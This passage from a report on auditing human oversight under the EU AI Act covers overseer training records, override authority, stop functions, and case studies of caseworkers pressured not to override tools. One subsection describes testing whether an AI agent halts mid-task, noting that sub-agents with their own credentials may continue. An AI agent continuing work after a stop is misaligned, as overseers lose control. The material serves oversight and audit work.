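Training courses, practice sessions and rules for handling AI output all leave documents, which auditors can usually obtain more easily than any other evidence. The AI Act requires overseers to have the "necessary competence". To check this, an auditor has to break competence down into facts that documents can confirm or contradict, such as who oversees the system, what that person had to learn, when they learned it and how they were tested.

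A training file can contain evidence of attendance, tested knowledge or performance on the job. An attendance list shows that a benefits caseworker was at the training, and a test result shows that the caseworker could answer certain questions that day. Evidence of performance would show how the same person handles real applications months later, with a backlog, including applications that the software gets wrong.

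Attendance records may be enough to meet the Act's general duty on AI literacy in Article 4. The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, which predates the 2026 amendments, says the article does not oblige employers to measure what their staff know. Linklaters' *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers*, a law firm's summary of the guidance, says an internal record of attendance is sufficient. In *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, recommends recording the type, content and length of the training and who took part, and does not expect a certificate.

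The same file may not be enough for overseers under the stricter Article 26(2). *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) proposes different evidence for each level of responsibility. For staff in general, a record of awareness training would be enough. For people whose work involves an AI system, the employer would need records of training on that system and written reasons why the training suits the role and its risks. For overseers, the employer would need a documented assessment of competence, reviewed at least once a year or when the system changes.

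### Who oversees the system

A role description and a letter of appointment should name the caseworker, the system, the tasks and the start date. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates the EU's own institutions, also wants the task description to state explicitly that the person may override the system. This is an item in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for those institutions.

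An auditor can conclude from a signed appointment that the office chose somebody and told them so, but not that this person ever opens a file. An office could appoint a department head who never sees an application, or write the letter the week before the audit and backdate it. Comparing the name and date with the user accounts that approved the first decisions would expose an appointee who never sees applications and might expose a backdated letter.

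Qualifications are harder to fake but easy to overrate. A diploma in social law is good evidence that a caseworker once learned the benefits rules, but it doesn't show whether they know that this software misreads the accounts of self-employed applicants. Years of service have the same weakness if the caseworker spent them on other tasks, as the knee-scan experiment suggested.

The EDPS recommends an up-to-date competency matrix, a table of the knowledge and skills that each role requires. An auditor can use it to check whether each overseer meets the requirements if the office wrote it before choosing its overseers. An office that writes it afterwards can fit the requirements to the people already doing the job.

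### What the overseer has learned

The provider's instructions for use are the best standard for judging a course's content. Article 13 of the AI Act requires them to cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that may affect that accuracy, and the human oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. If the instructions include a warning about self-employed applicants and the training slides don't mention them, the course was incomplete, regardless of attendance.

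The instructions show only what the office could have known. Some offices may ask caseworkers to sign a statement that they have read them, but caseworkers can sign without having done so. The European Commission warned in its questions and answers on AI literacy that asking staff to read the instructions may be insufficient.

Training also has to match the version of the system in use. If caseworkers took a course in March and in June the provider changed how the system reads bank statements, their certificates cover a version the office no longer uses. The EDPS notes that a change in a system's logic can make earlier training obsolete, and it recommends reviewing the oversight protocol after every update. An auditor can check this quickly by comparing the provider's release notes with the dates in the training file.

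The value of an assessment result depends on the questions. A caseworker can pass a multiple-choice quiz on the definition of automation bias by guessing, by retrying until the software accepts the answers, or by asking a colleague who has taken it. A file that contains only the word "passed" doesn't show how the caseworker passed, so the auditor also needs the questions, the pass mark and the number of attempts.

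No standard test is available to solve this problem. Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 calls for. They cite a 2024 systematic review that found the validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public, and that few had undergone more than basic validity checks. They advise against introducing certificates yet, because these would lend "the look of rigour to untested courses".

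Even without a general scale of AI literacy, an office can test whether its caseworkers can oversee a particular system. It can give them old applications with the software's recommendations, then check their decisions against the right answers that experienced staff have established. The EDPS recommends training exercises that use known failures, and periodic tests of how well people decide without the system's help. These periodic tests would show whether a caseworker still knows the rules on housing aid after two years of mostly approving recommendations.

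### What the overseer is supposed to do

A written protocol should tell caseworkers when to accept an output, when to question it and when to override it. For the benefits office, it might contain these rules:

- Accept a recommendation only after comparing the income figure with the payslips or bank statements.
- Question it if the applicant is self-employed, if the account shows a large one-off payment, or if the software could not read an attachment. Ask the applicant or a colleague before deciding.
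- Override it if a document in the file contradicts it, and record which document.

An auditor can check whether rules like these address the errors described in the provider's instructions, and can later compare the rules with real decisions. Neither is possible with a protocol that tells caseworkers to "exercise professional judgement where appropriate", because any behaviour would comply with it. Even a detailed protocol, like the one Uber relied on in Amsterdam, is evidence only of what the organisation wanted. An office can now have a language model draft a convincing protocol in minutes, so a well-written protocol is no longer a sign that anyone there has thought about the system.

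An escalation path sets out whom the caseworker should contact if they cannot resolve a problem alone. The EDPS recommends a formal procedure for disagreements between two overseers, or between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence in its output. The procedure should include a tie-breaker and, if necessary, a referral to senior management. The auditor can ask to see a case that went through it. If the office has handled 12,000 applications in a year and cannot produce one, the auditor cannot tell from the document alone whether no serious disagreement arose or nobody knows that the procedure exists.

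Documents generally reveal gaps better than they prove competence. If a caseworker approved decisions on 2 March and first received training on 9 March, the auditor has found a week without evidence of competence. If all the dates and versions match, the auditor still knows only that the office met the preconditions for competent oversight.

### A bad and a good training record

The two hypothetical records below concern the same caseworker. The software company installed version 4.2 of the benefits system on 10 January 2028.

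| | Bad record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Person | "Housing team, 14 staff" | Caseworker 7, previously in pensions; no earlier experience with housing aid |
| System | "AI tools" | Housing-aid system, version 4.2 |
| Content | "Responsible use of AI", a one-hour video | Two days on income rules for housing aid, the provider's list of known errors, the override protocol and practice files |
| Date | 14 January 2028 | 17 and 18 January 2028 |
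| Assessment | "Completed" | 30 old applications: 10 with wrong recommendations, 5 with a problem the software had not flagged, 15 without errors |
| Pass mark | None | Override at least 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations and at most 2 of the 15 right ones; find at least 4 of the 5 unflagged problems |
| Result | "100% completion rate" | Overrode 8 wrong recommendations and 1 right one; found 2 unflagged problems; failed |
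| Follow-up | None | Practice with unflagged problems on 24 January; found 4 out of 5 in new files on 25 January |
| Assignment | Not stated | Overseer from 26 January, after passing |
| Next review | "Annual refresher" | At the next version, or by 25 January 2029 |
| Evidence kept | Attendance list | Test files, answers, and the name of an assessor who is not the caseworker's manager |

The bad record may well be adequate for Article 4, but an auditor could not conclude from it that this caseworker knows anything about housing aid or the system. The good record links a person's test result to a version of the system and a set of known errors. The failed first attempt makes the record more credible because it shows that the test was hard enough to find a weakness and that the office acted on it. The assessment also separates the two kinds of wrong decision, so a caseworker could not pass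 by rejecting everything.

Even the good record has limits. It covers only five unflagged problems, and someone who notices only half of such problems would find at least four of the five by luck about 19% of the time. The caseworker also knew that it was a test, had no backlog and had just spent two days hearing about the software's errors. Training did not stop the physicians in the Pakistani trial from following wrong advice, so the office has to look at later work before it can judge performance on the job.

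An office could also falsify the good record, but that would take more effort. It would have to invent answers to 30 files that the auditor can open and compare, or coach the caseworker on those files. The auditor can make coaching harder by choosing the test files from a larger pool.

### The Spanish supervisor's guide

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a practical guide to Article 14 that it developed with companies in a regulatory sandbox, a programme for trying out compliance under supervision. AESIA last revised it on 10 December 2025, before the 2026 amendments. The guide is not binding and is meant to help organisations until the harmonised standards are ready.

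One of AESIA's two running examples is a system that recommends how much aid to grant to families, which closely resembles the benefits office case. AESIA advises that a public official should examine each recommendation and validate the amount. The system should record both its proposal and the official's final decision so that they can be compared later.

AESIA treats competence as part of what it calls a governance model. The model includes an organisational structure that brings together managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. It also includes procedures for supervising the system from its conception onwards, regular risk assessments, and training plans for everyone who works with the system. The training should cover the system's built-in measures, its monitoring screens and the governance model. The provider supplies guidance on governance, and the deployer adapts it to its organisation.

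AESIA also recommends an evaluation after the training to check that people have absorbed it, which goes beyond recording attendance. In its other example, an insulin pump, AESIA calls for continuous evaluation, with particular attention when a new version changes the data or the model. But it sets no pass mark and, apart from a separate measure that uses deliberate errors, does not describe what an evaluation should contain, so a ten-question quiz could count.

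The guide lists 32 items of technical documentation: 20 for the provider, 11 for the deployer and one for both. Twenty-four of the items concern other parts of the Act and are requirements documents and manuals on subjects such as data, accuracy and cybersecurity. The deployer's items most relevant to oversight are a document on its governance model, an explanation of how much autonomy the system has, and the procedure for that level of autonomy.

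The training plan and its evaluation belong in the document on the governance model, but the list of documents has no separate item for an individual overseer's results. A benefits office could assemble every document on the list and still be unable to show that a particular caseworker had passed any assessment.

AESIA offers an Excel self-assessment workbook for each of 12 requirements, including human oversight. AESIA's *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines* (2025) explains how they work. For each recommended measure, an organisation using a workbook rates how difficult the measure would be to carry out and chooses one of eight levels of "maturity". The levels run from "not documented or implemented", through combinations of partly and fully documented or implemented, to a level for measures the organisation considers unnecessary. The workbook then generates the basis of a plan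 for the remaining work.

This is a sensible planning tool. A small company can see within a day which measures it lacks, and it can propose its own measures for the authorities to assess. But the organisation grades itself, and the scale has no level for "implemented and found to work", so an office whose caseworkers have all watched the one-hour video could truthfully choose "documented and implemented" for training.

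### A worked checklist for recruitment

Researchers in Pisa and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo have written a much more detailed checklist for AI systems that score and rank job applicants. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and its annex on technical documentation into 94 requirements, with 488 guiding questions, 40 of them on human oversight. Providers are supposed to answer these questions with evidence such as test results and system documentation.

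The table applies four of the questions, in shortened form, to a hypothetical company that sells recruitment software. The answers are invented.

| Question | Answer that proves little | Answer an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Have overseers learned to recognise unsuitable input or conditions? | "All recruiters complete our onboarding." | Training files on CVs in languages or layouts the company has not tested, with dates and each recruiter's answers |
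| How do you verify that recruiters interpret the output correctly? | "In our survey, 92% found the scores clear." | Recruiters' decisions on sample cases, including two applicants whose scores differ by less than the margin of error |
| When should a recruiter disregard or override the output? | "Whenever their judgement requires it." | A list of situations, such as a foreign degree the system does not recognise, with steps for each |
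| If several people review a case, how do you handle disagreements? | "The team discusses them." | The name of the person who decides, a deadline and records of past disagreements |

The questions that begin with "how" or "when" are more useful than those that begin with "have" or "are", since a plain "yes" doesn't answer them. Punzi and colleagues include both kinds, and one of their yes-or-no questions is whether overseers are adequately trained to recognise the risks. They also suggest surveys to verify that recruiters interpret the output correctly, but surveys are weak evidence on their own, as the interviews after the knee-scan experiment showed.

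Some companies will be unable to answer certain questions, even if they are willing to. If recruitment software relies on another company's language model, the software's provider may not know enough about that model to describe its weaknesses in the manual. Punzi and colleagues warn that the employer then lacks this information too, and may struggle to oversee the system.

The checklist has not yet been shown to improve oversight. Punzi and colleagues illustrate its use with a simplified example and leave empirical evaluation to future work.

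### How breast screening certifies competence

The United States has a much older system for certifying people who make difficult judgments in breast screening. Under federal rules based on the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a doctor who interprets mammograms must have a medical licence and specialist training, and must have interpreted 240 examinations under supervision within six months. To remain qualified, the doctor must interpret at least 960 examinations every two years and continue their education. They also need eight hours of training in any new type of mammography before working with it independently.

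Clinics must also follow up suspicious findings, compare them with biopsy results and analyse each doctor's outcomes at least once a year. The regime therefore covers supervised practice, recent practice, changes in technology and performance on the job, none of which an attendance list can show.

The benefits office could fairly cheaply require new caseworkers to decide their first 50 applications under supervision, handle a minimum number each month and retrain after each software update. Checking their results would be harder because no test comparable to a biopsy can establish whether an applicant was entitled to housing aid. An experienced colleague would have to reassess a sample of files without seeing the software's recommendation.

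Even the American rules only require clinics to follow up findings that a doctor reported as suspicious. A clinic may never hear of a cancer that the doctor missed if the patient goes elsewhere, a gap that resembles the problem of omission errors. Skill does not remove automation bias, which affected even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment.

### The case for and against checklists

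With a checklist, an auditor can establish in an afternoon whether the benefits office has appointed its overseers, trained them on the current version of the system and written down an escalation path. Two auditors who use the same list should reach much the same answers, so it is possible to compare offices and treat them equally. An experiment on the office's caseworkers would need specialists in research methods, weeks of preparation and enough test cases to produce a reliable result.

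Small organisations benefit most from this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) recognises that without concrete standards, companies that can't afford a compliance department may not know whether they are complying with the law, and some may hesitate to use AI at all. EU lawmakers have partly addressed such concerns. The 2026 amendments extended simplified templates for technical documentation to companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

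Langer and colleagues mainly object that a checklist can lead an auditor to assume compliance when the oversight does not work. Their three sample items closely follow Article 14: the overseer has been made aware of their tendency to trust AI output too much, has received adequate training to understand the system, and has a stop button. The benefits office could tick all three on the day it installs the software, and its caseworkers could still approve every wrong refusal for the next year.

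Adding more items does not solve this problem, because the list has no natural end. Langer and colleagues note that one could keep adding ever more detailed requirements about the overseer's skills or the length of a shift. Some of the most important requirements are psychological, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a person "understands" a system well enough. An organisation can therefore justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

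*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025), another attempt to turn the AI Act into practical checks, includes no empirical tests of human oversight. It classifies each check as either an empirical test or a review of processes and safeguards. Five of the seven checks for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are reviews, including the one on whether operators can supervise the system and intervene. Three of the seven oversight checks concern users' consent and preferences and have little to do with overseers.

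The objection is much stronger against some items than others. A checklist works well for establishing facts, such as whether a stop button exists or whether a course took place before the caseworker's first decision. "Adequate training" and "aware of automation bias" are conclusions, so an auditor who ticks them records only somebody's opinion. The EDPS states that its own checklist, which is more demanding than the three sample items, is not a formal tool for assessing compliance. A regulator could reasonably fail an office for missing documents, but should require more than complete documents to pass one.

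## Checking whether overseers have the power to override

A letter of appointment may tell a caseworker that they can override the housing-aid software. The caseworker may still find that the screen rejects any other decision, that the schedule allows two minutes per file, or that a manager complains about every override. Authority has four parts, and an auditor can inspect each one:

- Formal power: the office's rules allow this person to reject an output or halt the system. The auditor reads the job description and the rules on who may decide what.
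- A working function: the software carries out the overseer's decision. The auditor tries it.
- Time and information: the overseer can study the case before the output takes effect. The auditor looks at the caseload and at what the screen shows.
- Freedom from penalty: overriding does not cost the overseer extra work, a poor appraisal or a reprimand. The auditor reads appraisal criteria and talks to staff.

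Some overseers lack even formal power. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes how England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

An auditor can use simple arithmetic to check whether overseers have enough time to override. Suppose a caseworker handles 30 files a day, one recommendation in ten is wrong, and an override takes 12 minutes longer than an acceptance. Correcting the errors then takes 36 minutes a day. If the schedule has no room for that, the caseworker can correct the errors only by falling behind.

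### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer has:

- causal power, meaning the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do and when;
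- self-control, meaning the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which an exhausted or hopelessly bored person may lack;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risks and gives other people's interests their proper weight.

Causal power includes both the formal power to override and a working override function. Time and information mainly affect epistemic access, but an overseer who has only a split second to press the override button also lacks causal power.

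Penalties for overriding are harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, from options that are real but unattractive. An override that leads to a reprimand is a real option, so the caseworker still has causal power but may no longer want to use it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseers who have to file a report after every override. If they doubt that they can justify the override, they may let the output stand.

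An auditor who works through Article 14(4) point by point could miss a manager who punishes overrides. Sterz and colleagues find that points (a) and (c) correspond to epistemic access, and points (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the Act. Article 26(2) offers a better basis for objecting, since that manager is hardly giving overseers the authority and support it requires.

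The four conditions help an auditor identify what is missing, but they don't set a pass mark. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given use of AI requires. They also say some links between working conditions and effectiveness still need empirical research. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, applies the same conditions to the overseer's job. It suggests that more motivating work could make fitting intentions more likely, but concedes that design may not stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

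### Trying out each function

In auditing, a walk-through follows a single case through a whole process. Someone presses the override button and the auditor observes what happens, which provides the empirical test that the oversight checks by Buscemi and colleagues lack.

Article 14(4)(d) lists disregarding, overriding and reversing an output separately, and software may allow one without the others. Overriding in this narrower sense means entering a different decision, and reversing means undoing an output that has already taken effect. The table applies the tests to the benefits office.

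| Function | What the auditor does | What counts as a failure | How delay matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Has a caseworker decide a test file without using the recommendation | The software won't close the file without a response to the recommendation, or fills it in as the default | The recommendation becomes final if nobody acts by a deadline |
| Override | Has a caseworker change a refusal to a grant, then follows the case as far as the letter and the payment | The caseworker's account lacks permission, or the original refusal goes out anyway | The change waits for approval while the refusal takes effect |
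| Reverse | Lets a test refusal take effect, then has a caseworker withdraw it | The record changes, but the payment stays blocked or another department keeps the old decision | The applicant loses a flat before the correction arrives |
| Stop | Has the overseer halt the system while it processes a batch of test files | Outputs continue, files are left in an unsafe state, or nobody can tell which decisions went out | Every second lets more outputs through |

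The auditor should set up these tests on a copy of the system with the same settings as the live one, so that no real applicant is harmed. An ordinary caseworker should perform them from their own account, without help. A demonstration by the software company's engineer, logged in as an administrator, shows only that the function exists.

Following the case to its end matters because the screen can show a decision that never takes effect. For example, a caseworker might change "refuse" to "grant" and see a confirmation, but an overnight update could then copy the software's original recommendation into the payment system. The caseworker may not find out that the override failed until the applicant complains.

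A failed test doesn't by itself show who is at fault. If no account can reverse a decision, the software company probably has a design problem. If a supervisor's account can reverse it but the caseworkers' accounts can't, the office has to explain why it assigned oversight to the caseworkers.

The office may answer that a supervisor must approve every override. This can be lawful, but the supervisor holds part of the authority, so the auditor also has to check whether the supervisor has the competence and time to use it. A supervisor who approves overrides for 14 caseworkers between meetings may be the weakest point in the process.

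### When the system acts faster than the overseer

A stop button can work perfectly and still be too slow. The number of outputs that escape is roughly

outputs per second × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect).

Suppose the software sends a refusal every three seconds. An overseer needs two minutes to notice that something is wrong and one minute to decide to stop it, and the system halts 15 seconds after that. By then, 65 refusals have gone out. A stop button that worked instantly would have prevented only five of them, so an auditor who times only the button misses most of the delay.

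The office can gain more by holding every refusal for 24 hours before sending it. An overseer who reacts within that time can stop all 65. Outputs can't be held back where a system has to act at once, as in a vehicle, so the overseer's information and training matter even more there. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight-control function sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had received inadequate training on this function and hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

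### Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using other software. An agent at the benefits office might request bank records, write to the applicant, cancel an old payment and set up a new one. An overseer who can reject only the final result may step in too late, after the earlier steps have already affected the applicant.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that people must be able to intervene while the agent is working. It recommends checking the agent's authority each time it tries to use a tool, such as a database or an email account, instead of giving it broad access at the start. A stop can also take effect at each check. If separate software blocks the next step, the stop doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction to halt.

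An auditor could test this by giving the agent a five-step task on a test file and having the overseer press stop after the second step. The auditor then checks the logs of the outside systems as well as the agent's own screen. The test fails if a third step goes through, or if the agent had passed part of the work to other agents and these carry on. This can happen because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, such sub-agents may hold their own credentials.

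Article 14(4)(e) requires the system to halt in a "safe state", which for an agent may not mean stopping immediately. If the agent has cancelled the old payment but not yet set up the new one, stopping there leaves the applicant without money. A safe stop would either restore the old payment or alert a person to the gap. The auditor should therefore repeat the test at different points in the task, especially between steps that belong together.

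Surapani and colleagues base their recommendations on a review of 89 sources and list enforcement while the agent is running among the main unsolved problems. They found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep those actions within the authority that person had delegated, and contest them afterwards. A provider's assurance that its agent "can be stopped at any time" therefore needs testing.

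### What call screeners in Allegheny County reported

A walk-through can't show whether people feel free to use the functions it tests. Some of the most detailed evidence on this comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there recommend whether the county should investigate a report of abuse or neglect, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Both see a risk score from an algorithm called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

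Screeners formally have plenty of authority. Allegheny County's human services department states that they "always maintain the discretion" to use the score as one part of a wider judgment (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). But the county's guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

In a study published in 2022, researchers spent about 37.5 hours at the hotline observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. Several felt pressure not to disagree with the tool too often. They had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the highest scores. They didn't know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but felt they had exceeded it in some months. Some admitted agreeing with the score against their own judgment, and one didn't want to be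 "accused of not using the tool".

Paperwork had a similar effect. Workers who overrode one of the highest scores had to explain their reasons in writing. The tool's designers added this step to make people reflect, but the workers found it tedious, and the researchers concluded that some may have followed the score to avoid writing an explanation. The workers could also use the form to report suspected errors in the tool. Some stopped doing so because they got no reply, or a reply explaining why the score was right.

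Abolishing written reasons for overrides would deprive auditors of useful evidence. An office could instead make the requirement less of a deterrent by asking for a short reason for acceptances too. Agreeing with the software would then save caseworkers less work, although the office would have to allow time for the extra writing.

The screeners also felt pressure to override high scores, even though doing so could annoy management. The colleagues who investigated the cases complained when the hotline sent them ones that seemed unnecessary, and they couldn't see the score that had prompted the decision.

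An unwritten limit on overrides can do as much damage as an official quota. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models this problem for caseworkers who can move homeless households from an emergency shelter to scarce longer-term housing. The number of available places and managers' scrutiny limit how many overrides caseworkers can make. Most overrides help modestly, while a few avert a crisis. Caseworkers therefore have a reason to save their overrides, but may have none left when a serious case arrives.

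Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office receives 100 recommendations a month, ten of them wrong, and stops at five overrides because they believe more would lead to an awkward talk. Even if the caseworker is competent enough to spot all ten errors, they will correct at most five, or 50%.

Managers still have good reasons to monitor overrides. In child welfare, wrongly overriding a high score could leave a child in danger. An auditor needs to know whether managers reopen the cases to see if the overrides were right, or only count the overrides.

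### Swedish caseworkers and the special working group

The pressure in Allegheny County was largely informal, but at Sweden's public employment service the written guidelines discouraged overrides. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (*Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, 2024) studied a tool used there to recommend whether to offer jobseekers a support programme called Prepare and Match. They analysed the agency's documents and interviewed 15 people in 2021, about half of them caseworkers and the rest more senior staff.

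Caseworkers formally made the decisions, but under the guidelines they were supposed to follow the tool in most cases. To offer the programme to someone the tool had rejected, a caseworker had to contact a special working group. The software also drafted the explanation for the jobseeker, and the agency instructed caseworkers not to change it.

Caseworkers lacked information as well. The tool estimated each person's chance of finding a job within six months but didn't show caseworkers the figure. In an example from Berman and colleagues, the tool rejects two long-term unemployed people as too far from the job market, one with an estimated chance of 5% and the other with 45%, which is close to the threshold. A caseworker who could see these figures would know that the second rejection was more open to question. Caseworkers also didn't learn that the tool was right for only 56% of young jobseekers,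 compared with 68% overall.

Some interviewees called the tool a "black box", and some caseworkers the agency itself interviewed were frustrated at not being in control of their cases. Berman and colleagues conclude that caseworkers could not oversee the tool and decide independently. Their findings concern the first version of the programme, which the agency replaced in April 2023.

Fredriksson and Rambjer, in *Prediction versus discretion*, write that final decisions at the same agency remain "at the discretion of individual caseworkers". Both descriptions can be accurate, because one concerns who formally decides and the other concerns how hard it is to decide differently from the system. An auditor who checked only who formally decides would have found no problem.

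The organisation also influences oversight outside Sweden. Researchers who studied a profiling algorithm in Poland's employment offices found that the technology, policy, the organisation and professional norms all shaped caseworkers' oversight.

### Blame without power

Suppose caseworkers at the benefits office have 90 seconds per file and need a manager's permission to disagree with the software. The office wrongly refuses aid to 40 families. An investigation finds a caseworker's signature on every refusal, and the office announces that it has disciplined the staff concerned.

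The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, Elish argues, the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The caseworkers in the example lacked at least the first two, so on this view their signatures don't make them responsible for the refusals, and blaming them is unfair. A caseworker who had the time, the information and the freedom to decide but signed without reading would be responsible. The office could share that responsibility, since the account allows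 more than one party to be responsible. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility may follow different rules.

According to Berman and colleagues, Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that these policies create a false sense of security and let vendors and public agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do. A regulator who accepts an overseer's presence as enough may therefore make matters worse by giving the organisation someone to blame.

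Overseers may not feel responsible for decisions they can't influence. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had a choice. Other people may still blame such overseers, so an organisation could hold them to account for failures that they feel have little to do with them.

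Fear of blame can also discourage overrides. The EDPS notes that overseers may hesitate to override an output in case it later proves correct. An auditor can check personnel records for this by comparing how managers treated someone who followed a wrong recommendation with how they treated someone who overrode a correct one. If only the second person received a warning, caseworkers have good reason to accept the software's recommendations.

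### What interviews can establish

Interviews can reveal unwritten rules. Staff in Allegheny County didn't need a document to believe that there was an acceptable number of overrides, and that belief alone changed some decisions. Interviews can also expose gaps in knowledge. If a caseworker says that they don't know how to stop the system, that is nearly conclusive evidence of a problem.

People are much less reliable when reporting how far a system influences them. One Allegheny screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. During the observation, the same screener switched from advising against an investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score, and explained, "I have to recommend it". The score was too low to trigger the county's special rule. The clinicians in the knee-scan experiment also wrongly denied that the AI had misled them.

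Interviews also can't prove that managers punish overrides. The Allegheny workers described what they perceived, and the analytics team may not have intended any limit. Interviews with thirteen people at one hotline can't show how common such pressure is elsewhere. Some employees may claim more freedom than they have because they fear for their jobs, and others who dislike the software may exaggerate the pressure to use it.

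An auditor can reduce these problems by choosing interviewees from the system's user accounts, rather than letting the manager pick them, and by keeping their names out of the report. Questions about particular events work better than questions about feelings. Caseworkers may simply say yes to "Do you feel free to override the system?", but the auditor can check their answers to "When did you last override it, how long did it take, and who spoke to you about it afterwards?" against the logs. If several caseworkers mention a monthly meeting about overrides, the auditor can ask for the minutes.

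## What override rates and review times from live use can show

If a caseworker tells an auditor that they override the housing-aid software about once a week, the auditor can check this against the software's logs, which record events as people use it. Logs can cover every decision over months of ordinary work, including days when nobody expected an audit. An auditor can easily use them to calculate the override rate and the time each review took, but can also easily misread both figures.

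### What a log has to contain

To reconstruct a review, an auditor needs to know what the caseworker saw, what they did about it and whether the decision was right. The table shows an invented entry for one application.

| What to record | Example | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown | Refuse, income above the limit; version 4.2 | Which recommendation the caseworker was judging |
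| Information available | Three payslips and a bank statement; caseworker opened only the statement | Whether they could have noticed the error |
| Time spent | File open for 7 minutes, with activity in 5 of them | Whether they had time to read it |
| Action | Changed to "grant"; payment system received the change at 15:30 | Whether the override took effect |
| Reason | One-off insurance payment counted as monthly income | Whether they found the error or guessed |
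| Later outcome | A colleague who saw neither the recommendation nor the decision also granted the aid | Whether the override was right |

Phiri (2026) writes in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* that many organisations can show that an override took place, but far fewer can show what the person knew at the time. This is a practitioner's post on a European Commission discussion forum, not a survey or the Commission's own view. One reply points out that nobody can reconstruct some facts later, such as what was on the screen and whether the decision was still reversible. For example, if the software company replaces a version in June, the office may be unable to find out what a caseworker saw in March. People also have to record their reasons at the time, because they can adapt them afterwards to fit the outcome.

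The later outcome is the hardest item to obtain. Since people who receive aid by mistake rarely complain, the office has to recheck some files itself.

### What the AI Act and the draft standards require

Article 12 of the Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Article 12 doesn't mention overrides, the reasons for them or review times, though a regulator could argue that a deployer can't monitor a system properly without a record of overrides.

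The European Commission's *Article 12* sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An auditor could therefore find out who checked a match, but not necessarily what each person concluded. The logs could also omit searches that wrongly produced no match.

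The six-month minimum for keeping logs, which other law such as data protection law can change, may be too short. If the following year's income check shows that a grant made in January was wrong, the office may already have deleted the log of the review.

Two draft standards add some detail. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, lists a "user override event" as an example of a log entry and human oversight as one of the triggers for logging (CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025)). But under the draft, organisations are to select the events they log according to risk, so the example doesn't oblige a provider to log every override. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's summary of the draft, most of the required information concerns technical errors, with timestamps and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The summary does not mention the overseer's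 reasons or the documents they opened.

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one and is meant to become a harmonised standard. Its table of contents, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists events that help deployers monitor a system and, for biometric identification, the people involved in the review. The draft is mainly for AI suppliers, so the benefits office will depend on what its supplier chooses to log.

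Neither standard was final in June 2026 (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). The European draft had gone out for comment on 28 May, with publication planned for 30 May 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18229-1*, 2026). Some AI standards may skip the final vote if the consultation goes well, and drafters who skip it deal with comments only in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If the logging standard takes that route, a request to include review times could come too late for the first edition. An office that wants this data would do better to ask for it in the purchase contract.

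### Police and prison staff who agree 95% of the time

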